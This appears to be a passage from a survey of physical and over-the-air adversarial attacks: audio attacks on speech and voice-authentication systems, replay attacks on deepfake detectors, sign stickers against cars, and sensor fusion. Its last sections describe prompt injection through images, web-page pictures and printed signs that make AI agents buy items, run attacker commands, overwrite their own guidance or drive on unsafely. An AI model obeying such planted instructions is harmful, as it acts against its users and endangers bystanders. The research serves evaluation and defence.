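Listening tests are a better guide than decibels, but they have gaps too. Abdullah and colleagues complain that these tests don't account for the listeners' age, first language and hearing range, the equipment, or background noise. Listeners' expectations also matter, because in several early attacks people could easily make out the hidden command once they knew there was one. A tester should play the audio to some people who suspect nothing and to others who know what to listen for, using the same loudspeaker and background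 noise as the attack.

### Small errors and reversed meanings

Word error rate has a similar weakness, because it ignores meaning. Suppose a commander says "do not cross the bridge before noon":

| Transcript | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "do cross the bridge before noon" | 1/7, or 14% | Reversed |
| "uh do not cross that bridge before noon okay" | 3/7, or 43% | Unchanged |

An attacker who wanted soldiers on the bridge that morning would much prefer the first transcript, although it has the better score.

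Armory's *Measurement Overview* includes an entailment measure to detect such attacks. It classifies each transcribed sentence by whether it follows from the true sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The first transcript above should count as a contradiction. The measure depends on software interpreting the meaning correctly, so people should check a sample of its decisions. It also gives little indication of how serious a contradiction is, since a wrong colour and a wrong target could both count as one.

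When an attack tries to make a model transcribe a sentence the attacker chose, Armory's software can report each score twice. It compares the transcript with what the speaker said to measure the damage, and with the attacker's sentence to measure how close the attack came to producing it.

The result also depends on how a tester averages word error rates. If a recogniser gets both words of a two-word command wrong and all 98 words of a speech right, the average of the two rates is 50%. Armory's total word error rate divides all the errors by all the words, which gives 2%. A tester who cares about short commands should report them separately, or a few long recordings will outweigh them in the total.

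### From files to rooms

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that an attacker could make a speech recogniser transcribe any recording as any sentence they chose, with 100% success and only slight distortion. The attack could produce up to 50 characters of text per second of audio, the most the system could output. It could also make the recogniser transcribe music as speech, or stop it from transcribing speech at all. The attacker knew everything about the model and gave it the file directly.

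Versions that could be played through loudspeakers soon followed. One early attack worked only with the loudspeaker, microphone and room that the attacker had used to prepare it. Researchers tested another in a chamber built to absorb all echoes, which removed the hardest part of the problem.

Abdullah and colleagues compared the attacks published by 2020. Several had worked on something other than a file:

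| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Preparation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in a song | Full | Not given | 1.5 m |
| Command hidden in other clean audio | Full | 18 hours | 0.5 m |
| Command hidden in clean audio, for commercial devices | Black-box | 1,500 queries; 4.6 hours | 5 cm to 2 m |
| Command that sounds like noise | Black-box | 10 queries; seconds | About 30 cm |
| Command in ultrasound | Black-box | Not given | 1.5 m |
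| Command sent by laser to the microphone | Black-box | Not given | 110 m |
| Distorted speech that the recogniser gets wrong | None | 15 queries; seconds | Telephone network |

None of the attacks that used sound had reached 20 feet (6 metres), which is roughly the corner-to-corner distance of a typical American room by the review's estimate. The laser had by far the longest range, but it exploits the microphone, so it is a poor test of the model's robustness.

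Abdullah and colleagues concluded that gradient-based attacks had made little progress outside the laboratory. They saw more promise in signal-processing attacks, which exploit differences between human hearing and the way speech recognisers summarise frequencies. These attacks need little knowledge of the model and take only seconds to prepare. However, people hear the hidden commands as noise, and the attack that worked over the telephone network could only introduce errors into a transcript, without controlling what it said.

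The comparison is less fair than it looks because many of the entries for what an attack couldn't do record the opinion of its inventors, who had never tried. The two signal-processing attacks that did best also came from members of the review team.

The review's most surprising result is that attacks on one copy of a recogniser almost never worked on another, even when Abdullah and colleagues trained both with the same design, data and random starting numbers. They attributed this to small random differences in how graphics chips carry out the training. Attacks on image models, by contrast, often transfer even between different designs. The song attack on Kaldi did transfer to a commercial system that may have been based on the same model, but not to a recogniser of a different design.

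Later results suggest that this doesn't hold for systems that recognise voices. If it held for all speech systems, an attacker without the exact model would be unlikely to succeed using gradients.

### RAND's test on Mandarin speakers

Zhang and colleagues at RAND imagined enemy agents talking by radio while US forces intercept the signal and use software to try to identify each speaker and transcribe the words. The agents can alter the sound before sending it, but they must still be able to understand each other, and they can't use encryption.

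The researchers first repeated the Carlini-Wagner attack on a digital file. They recorded "we plan on retreating" and altered the recording until a speech recogniser transcribed it as "continue forward", though they could not hear the change. The attack took about a minute of computing for each second of audio, which is fast enough for a prepared message but not for a conversation.

They then measured how well a speaker-identification model recognised 100 people speaking Mandarin, using the same attack and three simple changes:

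| Change to the clips | Speakers identified correctly, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

RAND's experiment can't support its general conclusion that optimised attacks on such systems are less effective than traditional tricks like static. RAND used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for changes that alter a transcript, against a model that identifies voices, so the fall from 82% to 70% was a side effect. A fair comparison would include an attack optimised to disguise the speaker, and would keep all altered speech understandable to the agents' colleagues.

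The success of the lower sampling rate also calls for cautious interpretation. RAND reports that a cut of just 10% did significant damage and that listeners couldn't hear it. In a recording with 16,000 samples per second, such a cut removes only the frequencies between 7,200 and 8,000 hertz, which seems too little to disguise a voice. The model may have processed the clips as if they still had the original rate, which would change their speed and pitch. As a simple remedy, RAND suggests converting every signal to the same low rate and training the model at that rate.

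The simple changes are also easier to spot. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the clips by their acoustic properties, those with static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate formed separate groups. Clips altered by the optimised Carlini-Wagner attack were much harder to tell from normal ones. A check for tampering might therefore catch the most effective change in the table but miss the Carlini-Wagner attack.

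RAND also sent attacked and unaltered clips through a real radio. The received audio contained too much static for software to transcribe either kind, so the experiment can't show whether the attack would survive a better link.

The RAND report describes a stronger attack on voice recognition, called FAKEBOB, which needs only queries to the target. RAND reports that it succeeded in 34% to 68% of tests on models it wasn't built for and in 70% to 100% of tests over the air. RAND cautions that researchers typically run over-the-air tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, but it still thought such attacks might be approaching practical use.

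### Voice authentication through a loudspeaker

A bank that identifies customers by voice uses speaker verification software, which compares a caller's voice with a stored sample and accepts the caller if the similarity passes a threshold. An attacker wants the software to accept the wrong person.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, built a collection of about 630,000 attacks on software that verifies speakers by voice, totalling 800 hours. They used projected gradient descent to alter recordings of one person so that the software would accept the speaker as someone else. They played the recordings through three loudspeakers, costing about $50 to $300, and re-recorded them with three phones, costing about $310 to $900. The phone was always 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker, in a soundproof studio.

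The table gives results for two of the four verifiers they tested. In some rows, the attacker built the attack on the verifier itself. In the others, the attacker used the other three verifiers and relied on transfer. The last column is for an improved attack, which uses a neural network to imitate the loudspeaker and phone during the search:

| Verifier | Attack built on | As a file | Over the air | Over the air, improved attack |
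|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA | Three other verifiers | 70% | 58% | 76% |
| RawNet | RawNet | 100% | 34% | 67% |
| RawNet | Three other verifiers | 89% | 80% | 81% |

These attacks transferred well, unlike those that Abdullah and colleagues tried on speech recognisers. Attacks built on several verifiers at once transferred much more often than attacks built on only one, which transferred between 11% and 78% of the time, depending on the pair of verifiers.

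The RawNet results show how a test can underestimate a well-informed attacker. When playing audio through a loudspeaker, an attacker with a copy of RawNet succeeded 34% of the time, while one without it succeeded 80% of the time, so the informed attacker must have used a poor method. When Wang and colleagues built attacks using RawNet and two other verifiers together, about 80% to 89% still worked on RawNet after playback. Attacks built using all three verifiers probably relied less on fine details that the loudspeaker destroys.

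Wang and colleagues attribute RawNet's results to its design. It learns directly from the sound wave, while the other three verifiers start from a fixed summary of frequencies modelled on human hearing. An attack on those three has to change the summary, and such changes seem to survive playback better.

The equipment also mattered, but its price didn't reliably predict how well the attack worked. The simplest attack on RawNet succeeded between 22% and 48% of the time, depending on the devices. The $90 loudspeaker gave the attacker the best results with every phone, and the $750 phone gave the worst with every loudspeaker.

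A soundproof studio has almost none of the echo and noise that a real room would add, and the phone never moved further away. The results therefore separate the effects of the equipment but don't show whether the attack works at a distance in an ordinary room. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes another attack whose success rate fell from 98% in digital tests to 50% when played aloud.

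Wang and colleagues also built a detector for doctored recordings. At the setting they chose, it missed 11% of attacks. It wrongly flagged 3% of genuine audiobook recordings but 20% of genuine recordings from YouTube, which have more varied noise and more speakers. A bank would soon switch off a detector that turned away one genuine caller in five. The attacks targeted only the verifiers, so an adaptive attacker who also tried to fool the detector might do better.

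### Speech recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on speech recognisers work more reliably across a room than earlier ones did, at least when the attacker only wants to spoil the transcript. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tests one that changes a summary of the speech and then rebuilds the sound from it, instead of adding noise to the original wave. The researchers played 100 English sentences, spoken by three people, through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded them on smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate was 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% for attacked speech.

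The clean speech went through the same loudspeaker and phones, so the equipment can't explain the difference. RAND's radio test lacked this control. But the phones faced the loudspeaker and the volume never changed, and the paper leaves other rooms, distances and noise levels to future work. Garbling the transcript also helps someone hide a conversation only if people can still follow the speech.

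Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that attacks that work through the air still tend to be audible. The study looks for ways to hide the changes to the audio and measures how much each method weakens the attack. It assumes the attacker knows the whole model.

Commercial voice assistants are a more realistic target, because the attacker can't inspect their models. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents AudioShield, which alters speech to stop recognisers from transcribing it. The attacker here is someone protecting their own privacy. The researchers played ten altered clips three times each to Google Assistant, Amazon Alexa and Apple's Siri. At 50 centimetres, the protection worked half the time, no better than the best rival method.

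Five successes in ten clips is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The researchers also count a sufficiently wrong transcript as a success, although they explain that background noise causes some of the errors at longer distances. An assistant that couldn't pick up a clip would therefore make the protection look good. Playing the unaltered clips from the same place would show how many of the errors AudioShield caused.

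### Detecting synthetic speech

A detector of synthetic speech is designed to distinguish a cloned or computer-generated voice from a real one, for example during a fraudulent phone call. Attackers can get past some of these detectors by playing the fake through a loudspeaker and recording it again, without optimising anything.

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played genuine and fake speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The 132.5 hours of recordings covered six languages, and the fakes came from four speech generators. They compared detectors by equal error rate, the share of fakes a detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine recordings. All six of the publicly available detectors they tested did worse after replay.

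The researchers retrained the best design on other collections of speech, and its equal error rate still rose from 4.7% to 18.2% after replay. At a fixed threshold, the errors were almost all missed fakes:

| Type of speech | Correct, original file | Correct, after replay | Correct, after replay, detector trained with echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, from Bark | 83% | 41% | 57% |
| Fake, from VITS | 82% | 53% | 66% |
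| Fake, from XTTS v1.1 | 100% | 66% | 76% |
| Fake, from XTTS v2 | 100% | 59% | 74% |
| Genuine | 98% | 98% | 99% |

The last column shows a defence in which Müller and colleagues convolved the training speech with room responses, which cut the equal error rate to about 11%. They measured those responses in the same set-ups they used for the test, so the detector might do worse in a different room.

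Adding noise to the original files had little effect, changing detection of fakes by between −2.3 and +3.1 percentage points, depending on the generator. A tester who imitated a phone call by adding hiss would have wrongly concluded that the detector was safe. The noise was fairly mild, since the speech always had at least 30 times its power. But the contrast suggests that echo and the equipment remove traces the detector relies on, while hiss only covers them.

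Fakes were generally harder to detect in lower-quality recordings, although the link was only moderate. Someone spreading a fake recording would normally want good sound, but someone using a fake voice on a call can blame poor sound on the connection.

Codecs can also make detectors mistake genuine speech for fake. Neural codecs use one network to compress speech and another to rebuild it, so even a genuine voice comes out partly machine-made. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applied seven neural codecs to three standard speech datasets and reports that they harm detection more than conventional compression does.

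Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detectors made more errors when codecs compressed speech to lower data rates. At low rates, DAC and EnCodec mainly made detectors worse at accepting genuine speech, while X-Codec caused more errors on fakes. The choice of codec can therefore help either someone passing off a fake or someone trying to discredit a real recording. Kim and colleagues also retrained a codec to preserve the differences that detectors need. They used one detector to guide the training, and several others improved too. This helps only if the phone company or app adopts the new codec.

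Another approach is to look for features of speech that compression doesn't alter. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) examined 36 simple measurements of genuine and synthetic speech. Only four strongly distinguished genuine speech from synthetic, and all four described the first formant, the lowest resonance of the throat and mouth. Across seven codec conditions, results using these four varied by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 13.1 using all 36.

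The measurements can give steady results without being accurate, and Sukhdeve and colleagues propose them as a supplement to more accurate neural detectors. The four measurements are also closely related, so together they provide little more evidence than one. The fakes came from standard collections whose makers had no reason to imitate a natural first formant, but an attacker who knew about the check would have a reason to do so.

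## Does fooling the model defeat the system around it?

A model's mistake does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. When a car's detector misses a stop sign in one video frame, the car's software may still have the sign stored from an earlier frame. A second sensor may provide data that conflicts with the camera's, a fixed rule may override the model, or the driver may brake. An attack succeeds at the system level only if it changes what the whole system does.

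*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three published attacks that hide objects from a self-driving car's detectors. It included the car's tracking, planning and control software and measured outcomes such as collisions. Attacks that hid objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the car's behaviour, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026).

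### Thirty attacks on four cars

Several of the same researchers then tested cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models that read traffic signs with a camera and display them to the driver. They chose the four from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but don't say which ones they tested.

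Researchers put printed stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to hide them from four cars. The stickers came from three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. The researchers designed each sticker on a public detector and relied on it also working against the car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two public detectors, that made 30 combinations.

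The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed limit sign when passing it.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Success against the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

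The cars recognised every sign that had no stickers. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid a sign, and the other two hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. The low average therefore understates the risk for that car.

None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. Poor copies probably don't explain the failures, because the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the original models. The small number of drives is a bigger limitation, because three failures in three drives are compatible with an attack that works up to 63% of the time. The researchers also estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

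### What happens when a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was defeating the attacks. To check, they parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time until they had passed its location, whereas a tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds.

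An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, because a single clear look defeats it. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. Suppose the car has m chances to memorise a sign, and the attack works with probability x at each chance, independently of the others:

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

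The table shows the results for an attack that works half the time at each chance:

| Chances to memorise the sign | Hiding succeeds | Creating succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.8 points |

The usual score, which averages success over video frames, would be 50% in every row. With five chances, it overstates the success rate of hiding by 47 percentage points and understates that of creating by the same amount. These gaps are calculated from the formula. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars.

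They also applied a fuller version of the formula to printed attacks that they had tested outdoors on public detectors, with full knowledge of each model. FTE hid a stop sign in 47.5% of frames on average, but in only 3.1% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from the sign. A car with memory of earlier detections would probably have detected the sign at that distance, so the estimated system-level success rate was only 5.2%. SIB hid the sign in 87.1% of frames on average, and its estimated system-level success rate was 45.1%.

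Memory can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Measured frame by frame, SIB was about three times as successful at hiding signs as at creating false ones. With memory included, creating false signs succeeded 87.6% of the time, nearly twice as often as hiding real ones. Some refinements to attacks also matter less at the system level than frame by frame. One improved the creation of false signs by 22 points when measured frame by frame, but raised estimated system-level success only from 98.2% to 100%.

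But memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance. The one car without memory withstood all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the car that missed the stop signs had memory. The makers' detectors may differ too much from the public ones for most attacks to transfer.

The formula also holds only if the chances are independent, but an attack tends to succeed or fail on neighbouring video frames together. If an attack works either for the whole approach or not at all, memory does not change its success rate.

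The slow driving probably helped the cars detect the signs. At the test speed of 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 35 mph it takes about three. Suppose a car can memorise a sign in one second and an attack works 90% of the time in each second. The attack would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 73% of the time at 35 mph. A hiding attack that failed on the car park roof might therefore do better on a road.

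### Rules that overrule the model

The final output in the tests on cars was a sign on a display. In a self-driving car, the model's output passes through more software before it affects the wheels. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete driving programs in CARLA, the simulator also used to make Armory's street scenes. They placed patches in the simulated streets to make the car stop or leave its lane. The attacker knew everything about the model that processed the camera images, but couldn't see or change the rest of the program.

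In two of the programs, NEAT and TCP, the model predicts a path as a series of points, and a conventional controller turns the path into steering and speed. If the path veers too far from the direction of the next GPS target on the route, the program steers towards the target instead. Some patches made a model predict a wrong turn that the car never took.

Attacks that stopped the car carried over from one program to another more easily than attacks on steering. One likely reason is that the GPS rule corrects only the direction, so it doesn't help when a patch makes the car brake. A tester who tried only to push cars out of their lane could conclude that the rule had made the cars safe, even though an unexpected stop on a motorway can also cause a crash.

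All three programs came from a public competition, and Wong and colleagues knew of no real vehicle that used them. Results for other driving programs are less reassuring. *AD$^2$* (2026), which also used CARLA, found that disturbing only some of the camera's frames made driving significantly worse. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on planners that turn sensor data directly into a planned route. One patch raised a planner's rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%, but another planner's driving score fell by at most 3.3%. Testers therefore have to measure how much protection the surrounding software gives in each system.

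### Do more sensors help?

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, such as cameras and radar. Zhang and colleagues at RAND expect it to make attacks harder, because most attacks work on only one type of sensor. A printed patch on a vehicle's roof, for example, should have no effect on radar.

An attack that fools one sensor may not fool another. For example, metal reflectors confused RAND's radar model until the researchers retrained it, but they wouldn't fool a camera. However, RAND only simulated the reflections, tested each sensor separately and never attacked a combined system.

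The simplest form of fusion is a majority vote. If each of three sensors misses a target 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will miss it, and the vote will fail, 2.8% of the time. If they all fail in the same conditions, the vote will fail 10% of the time, as often as a single sensor.

RAND's own case study shows that sensors can fail together even when nobody is attacking them. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road at night. The car carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too.

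The car doesn't seem to have combined data from its sensors at all. Zhang and colleagues infer from the official investigation that the software relied on individual sensors as their detections came in. In the last 5.6 seconds, it reclassified the woman at least six times, and each change erased the record of her movements. It also treated anything it labelled "other" as stationary. By the time it classified her correctly, it had too little record of her movements to predict that she would cross the car's path.

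Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. According to RAND, investigators reported that this change would have prevented the collision. RAND recommends that fusion systems match each new detection to the objects they are already tracking, whatever the current label. Otherwise, an attacker might only need to make an object's label change repeatedly, rather than hide the object.

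More recent work tests fusion directly. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed recorded driving data and gave it to five models that combine a camera with radar. The table shows the mean average precision of the two that detect objects:

| Model | Camera: normal, then strongly blurred | Radar: normal, then with 70% of its points removed |
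|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | 0.363, then 0.272 | 0.380, then 0.370 |
| CRN | 0.473, then 0.354 | 0.575, then 0.559 |

The starting scores differ between the two sets of tests, so only the drops are comparable. Blurring the camera's pictures lowered each model's score by about a quarter, while losing most of the radar data lowered it by less than 3%. For one of the three models that estimate distance, blur increased the average error fivefold.

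Zhou and colleagues explain that such models often find objects in the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match them. The radar can refine the position of a car the camera has found, but it contributes little if the camera has missed the car, so an attacker may have to fool only the camera.

These disturbances were types of blur and lens distortion, not optimised patterns, and the researchers never disturbed both sensors at once. They tested only fusion models, so a camera-only model might have done even worse.

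Few studies have attacked sensor fusion, in which a system combines data from several sensors. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception. Only seven attacked a fusion system, and three of those interfered with just one type of sensor. Sixteen of the 48 suggested fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they studied.

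The review also describes physical objects designed to mislead a camera, lidar and radar at the same time, which would undermine RAND's assumption that attacks work on one type of sensor. Khan and colleagues added their own attack, tested only in simulation, which used an infrared laser against the camera and false signals against the lidar to create an object that wasn't there. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri go further and argue that fusion can amplify an error in perception, but they surveyed other research and did not test this themselves.

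### Weak points outside the model

A system can also fail when each of its models works about as well as its designers expected. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues describe trying to break machine-learning systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate didn't fix those weaknesses.

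In one common arrangement, a first model rejects unsuitable inputs and a second acts on the rest. If the first model accepts an unsuitable input, the second receives something its designers never planned for and behaves unpredictably. Testing the second model alone, on the kind of picture it normally receives, would not reveal this.

Fixing a weakness in a model can also be slow. Code that uses the model's outputs may depend on them following a familiar pattern, so engineers can't simply replace the model. Evtimov and colleagues recommend surrounding the model with separate checks, which are quicker to update.

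They also found that crude attacks were more likely than carefully calculated ones and just as hard to stop. But they don't name the systems or say how many weaknesses they found, so outsiders can't check how typical their experience was.

Some findings favour the defender. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every detail of the system, so a system that locks people out after several suspicious inputs could stop many attacks. Physical attacks on video also tended to work in some frames and fail in others, and a system could treat that inconsistency as a warning.

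In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) also argue for looking beyond the model. They say that most attack papers start when the attacker fools the model and skip earlier steps, such as gaining access and practising, where other security measures could intervene. Researchers who work on defences also overlook these measures. All 31 defences against evasion that Eykholt and colleagues counted in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs.

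A system-level test of the camera over the shop door would therefore include the program that changes the count when someone crosses a line on the floor. A thief who learns where the line is might get around it even while the detector and tracker work perfectly.

### Do people catch the errors?

Many systems rely on a person as the last safeguard, but there is little evidence about how well this works. In RAND's scenario, people check the software's findings, but RAND didn't test whether they would notice an attack.

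Laboratory studies show that whether people notice an attack depends heavily on its type. *IAP* (2025) showed 28 people with a background in machine learning pairs of pictures and asked which, if either, was altered. They spotted one kind of patch 94.5% of the time and another, designed to be hard to see, only 4.2% of the time. Unlike a security guard, the participants had a clean copy for comparison and knew that some pictures were altered. But a patch that faint might not survive being printed and captured by a camera.

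In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were also poor at spotting small changes to whole pictures but much better at spotting large ones. The paper suggests changes of 8/255, the usual limit in the standard test, may already be too easy to notice. Neither study involved people doing their normal jobs, where they would have many screens to watch and see few real attacks.

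Drivers may also have too little time to correct the system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes earlier work in which patterns on the road made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a typical driver could have reacted. The Uber car also had a human operator.

Whether people catch the software's mistakes depends as much on when they step in as on how well they see. In RAND's scenario, people review only positive detections, so they can reject a decoy but will never see a vehicle that the software has missed. The shop has the same problem. If the camera misses a thief on the way in, the two counts stay equal and the staff have no reason to look.

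## What changes when one general model sees, hears and acts?

In most of the systems described so far, a specialised model recognised something and ordinary software decided what to do. Some newer systems give both jobs to one general model, which takes in pictures, video or sound as well as text. An agent is a system that lets such a model act, for example by clicking through a website or planning a robot's movements.

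Many agents share a model, so one attack may work on several of them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open models, which anyone can download, are especially vulnerable to white-box attacks, and that a model that takes several types of input has the weaknesses of each. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (*MIP against Agent*, 2025) altered part of a desktop wallpaper or a picture on social media so that an agent running a Windows computer would write out a harmful program when it captured the screen. When they swapped the software that labels items on the screen, the pictures still worked in 40% to 98% of tests at the model's most predictable setting. But a wallpaper built to fool three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision failed on a fourth.

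A general model may also follow instructions in a picture, whereas a specialised sign reader can at worst misread a sign. Researchers use the term prompt injection for putting instructions into material that the model should only read. The harm can also be more direct, since the model may respond by making a purchase or ordering a vehicle to drive on.

### Two attackers

A dishonest seller might upload a picture to a shopping site that people's agents visit. Someone else might put up a printed sign where a robot or drone will see it. Their threat models could look like this:

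| | Seller | Person with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent buys the seller's product when another fits better | The robot drives on when it should stop, or the drone lands in the wrong place |
| Knows | The site's layout and what shoppers usually ask for | The robot's general task |
| Can practise on | The seller's own agent, and a copy of the model if it is open | The same commercial model, through its public interface |
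| Controls | One product picture | One sign |
| Constraints | The picture must still attract human shoppers, and the site decides where it appears | No access to the robot or its network, and bystanders may read the sign |
| Succeeds if | The purchase goes through | The robot makes the wrong movement |

As with photographs uploaded to chatbots, the seller's attack is digital but needs no break-in.

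### A hostile picture on a shopping site

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, ran the closest test to the seller's attack. Their agents take a screenshot, label the clickable items and prompt the model for an action. The model replies with, for example, "click 21", and ordinary code extracts the number and clicks. The seller can't know the number in advance, because a product's position and neighbours change from page to page, so the researchers used expectation over transformation with random page layouts instead of random camera angles. They searched for image changes that would make the model reply with the number of the seller's product in each layout. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit.

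The tests covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a practice shop. Han and colleagues used only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item when there was no attack, so every successful attack changed the agent's decision. The share of tasks in which the agent clicked on the attacker's item ranged from 85% to 96% across agents, with an average of 91.9%. For one agent, 90.0% of attacks produced the click and 86.9% led to a completed purchase, booking or choice of provider.

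This is strong evidence about an attacker who has the agent's code and a copy of its model. But all six models were open, and the 91.9% comes from page arrangements that the researchers had also used to build the pictures. They inserted the pictures in their own browser, so the pictures never went through a real website, which might have compressed or rejected them. Success was lower, at 69% to 80%, on home-service sites, which often show smaller pictures.

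Attack success rates are much lower when researchers count clicks instead of model outputs. When Han and colleagues counted clicks, three earlier attacks averaged at most 17.4% success. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on agents that operate computers, and success fell from 84.5% on the first of three measures to 20.3% from end to end. Another paper about dishonest sellers, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), acknowledges that its attacker also needs a screenshot of the page or a stable layout, which a real seller may not have.

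A seller who can't get a copy of the model can try attacking it with text in a picture. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added one line of text to a picture that gave the reply the attacker wanted, although the user had asked for something unrelated. A second model kept rewording the line based on the target's responses. The attack made GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro issue the attacker's exact command to another program at least 47% of the time, and it succeeded even more often at extracting private information.

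Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on a complete agent, OpenClaw, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and connected to a public chat channel. A picture posted there made the agent overwrite a file containing its own guidance, and a later message got it to run the attacker's code. This shows that the attack can work against a whole system, but a single demonstration doesn't show how often it would succeed. An attacker who needs many tries might also be noticed.

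### A misleading sign in front of a robot

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs against GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller open model. Their attacker can query the model but not inspect it, and knows the task and the developer's written instructions to the model. Software proposed short phrases, tried them on pictures of the scene and then adjusted the sign's colours. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on new pictures:

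| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on (digital) | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looking for a police car (digital) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car choosing its next move (digital) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robot car, printed sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small robot car, printed sign beside its path | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

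The printed signs worked in varied light and from different positions. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the robot car might hit something, then told it to proceed because the sign said to. The signs' success against InternVL looks less impressive because the model also made mistakes without a sign, especially in the driving task.

The robot-car figures appear to count the model's commands in response to photographs, not actual collisions. A drone flight simulation came closer to measuring movement. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the safe roof, but a sign reading "Safe to land" drew it to the dangerous one in 92% of runs.

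For the robot-car comparison, Burbano and colleagues removed the sign instead of replacing it with a harmless one. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, used a harmless note as a control. They put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was meant to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets, photographed the table from above and asked three models for a plan, without moving the arm. The harmless note, "Have a nice day!", never produced the attacker's result, while 20 hostile notes produced it in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

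The attacker in this test needs only paper and a printer, because the researchers wrote the notes in advance and didn't refine them. Notes worded as fake official orders succeeded 57% to 80% of the time with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the robot's task instructions, while labels such as "Default fruit basket" never worked. The 1,800 attack trials per model repeat 180 combinations of note, layout and instruction ten times each, so they are less informative than 1,800 different combinations would be.

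Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and obeyed it in only 90 trials. These figures, reported by Samarakoon and colleagues, contradict their explanation that Qwen did better because it overlooked the notes, and their claim that it always obeyed the ones it mentioned.

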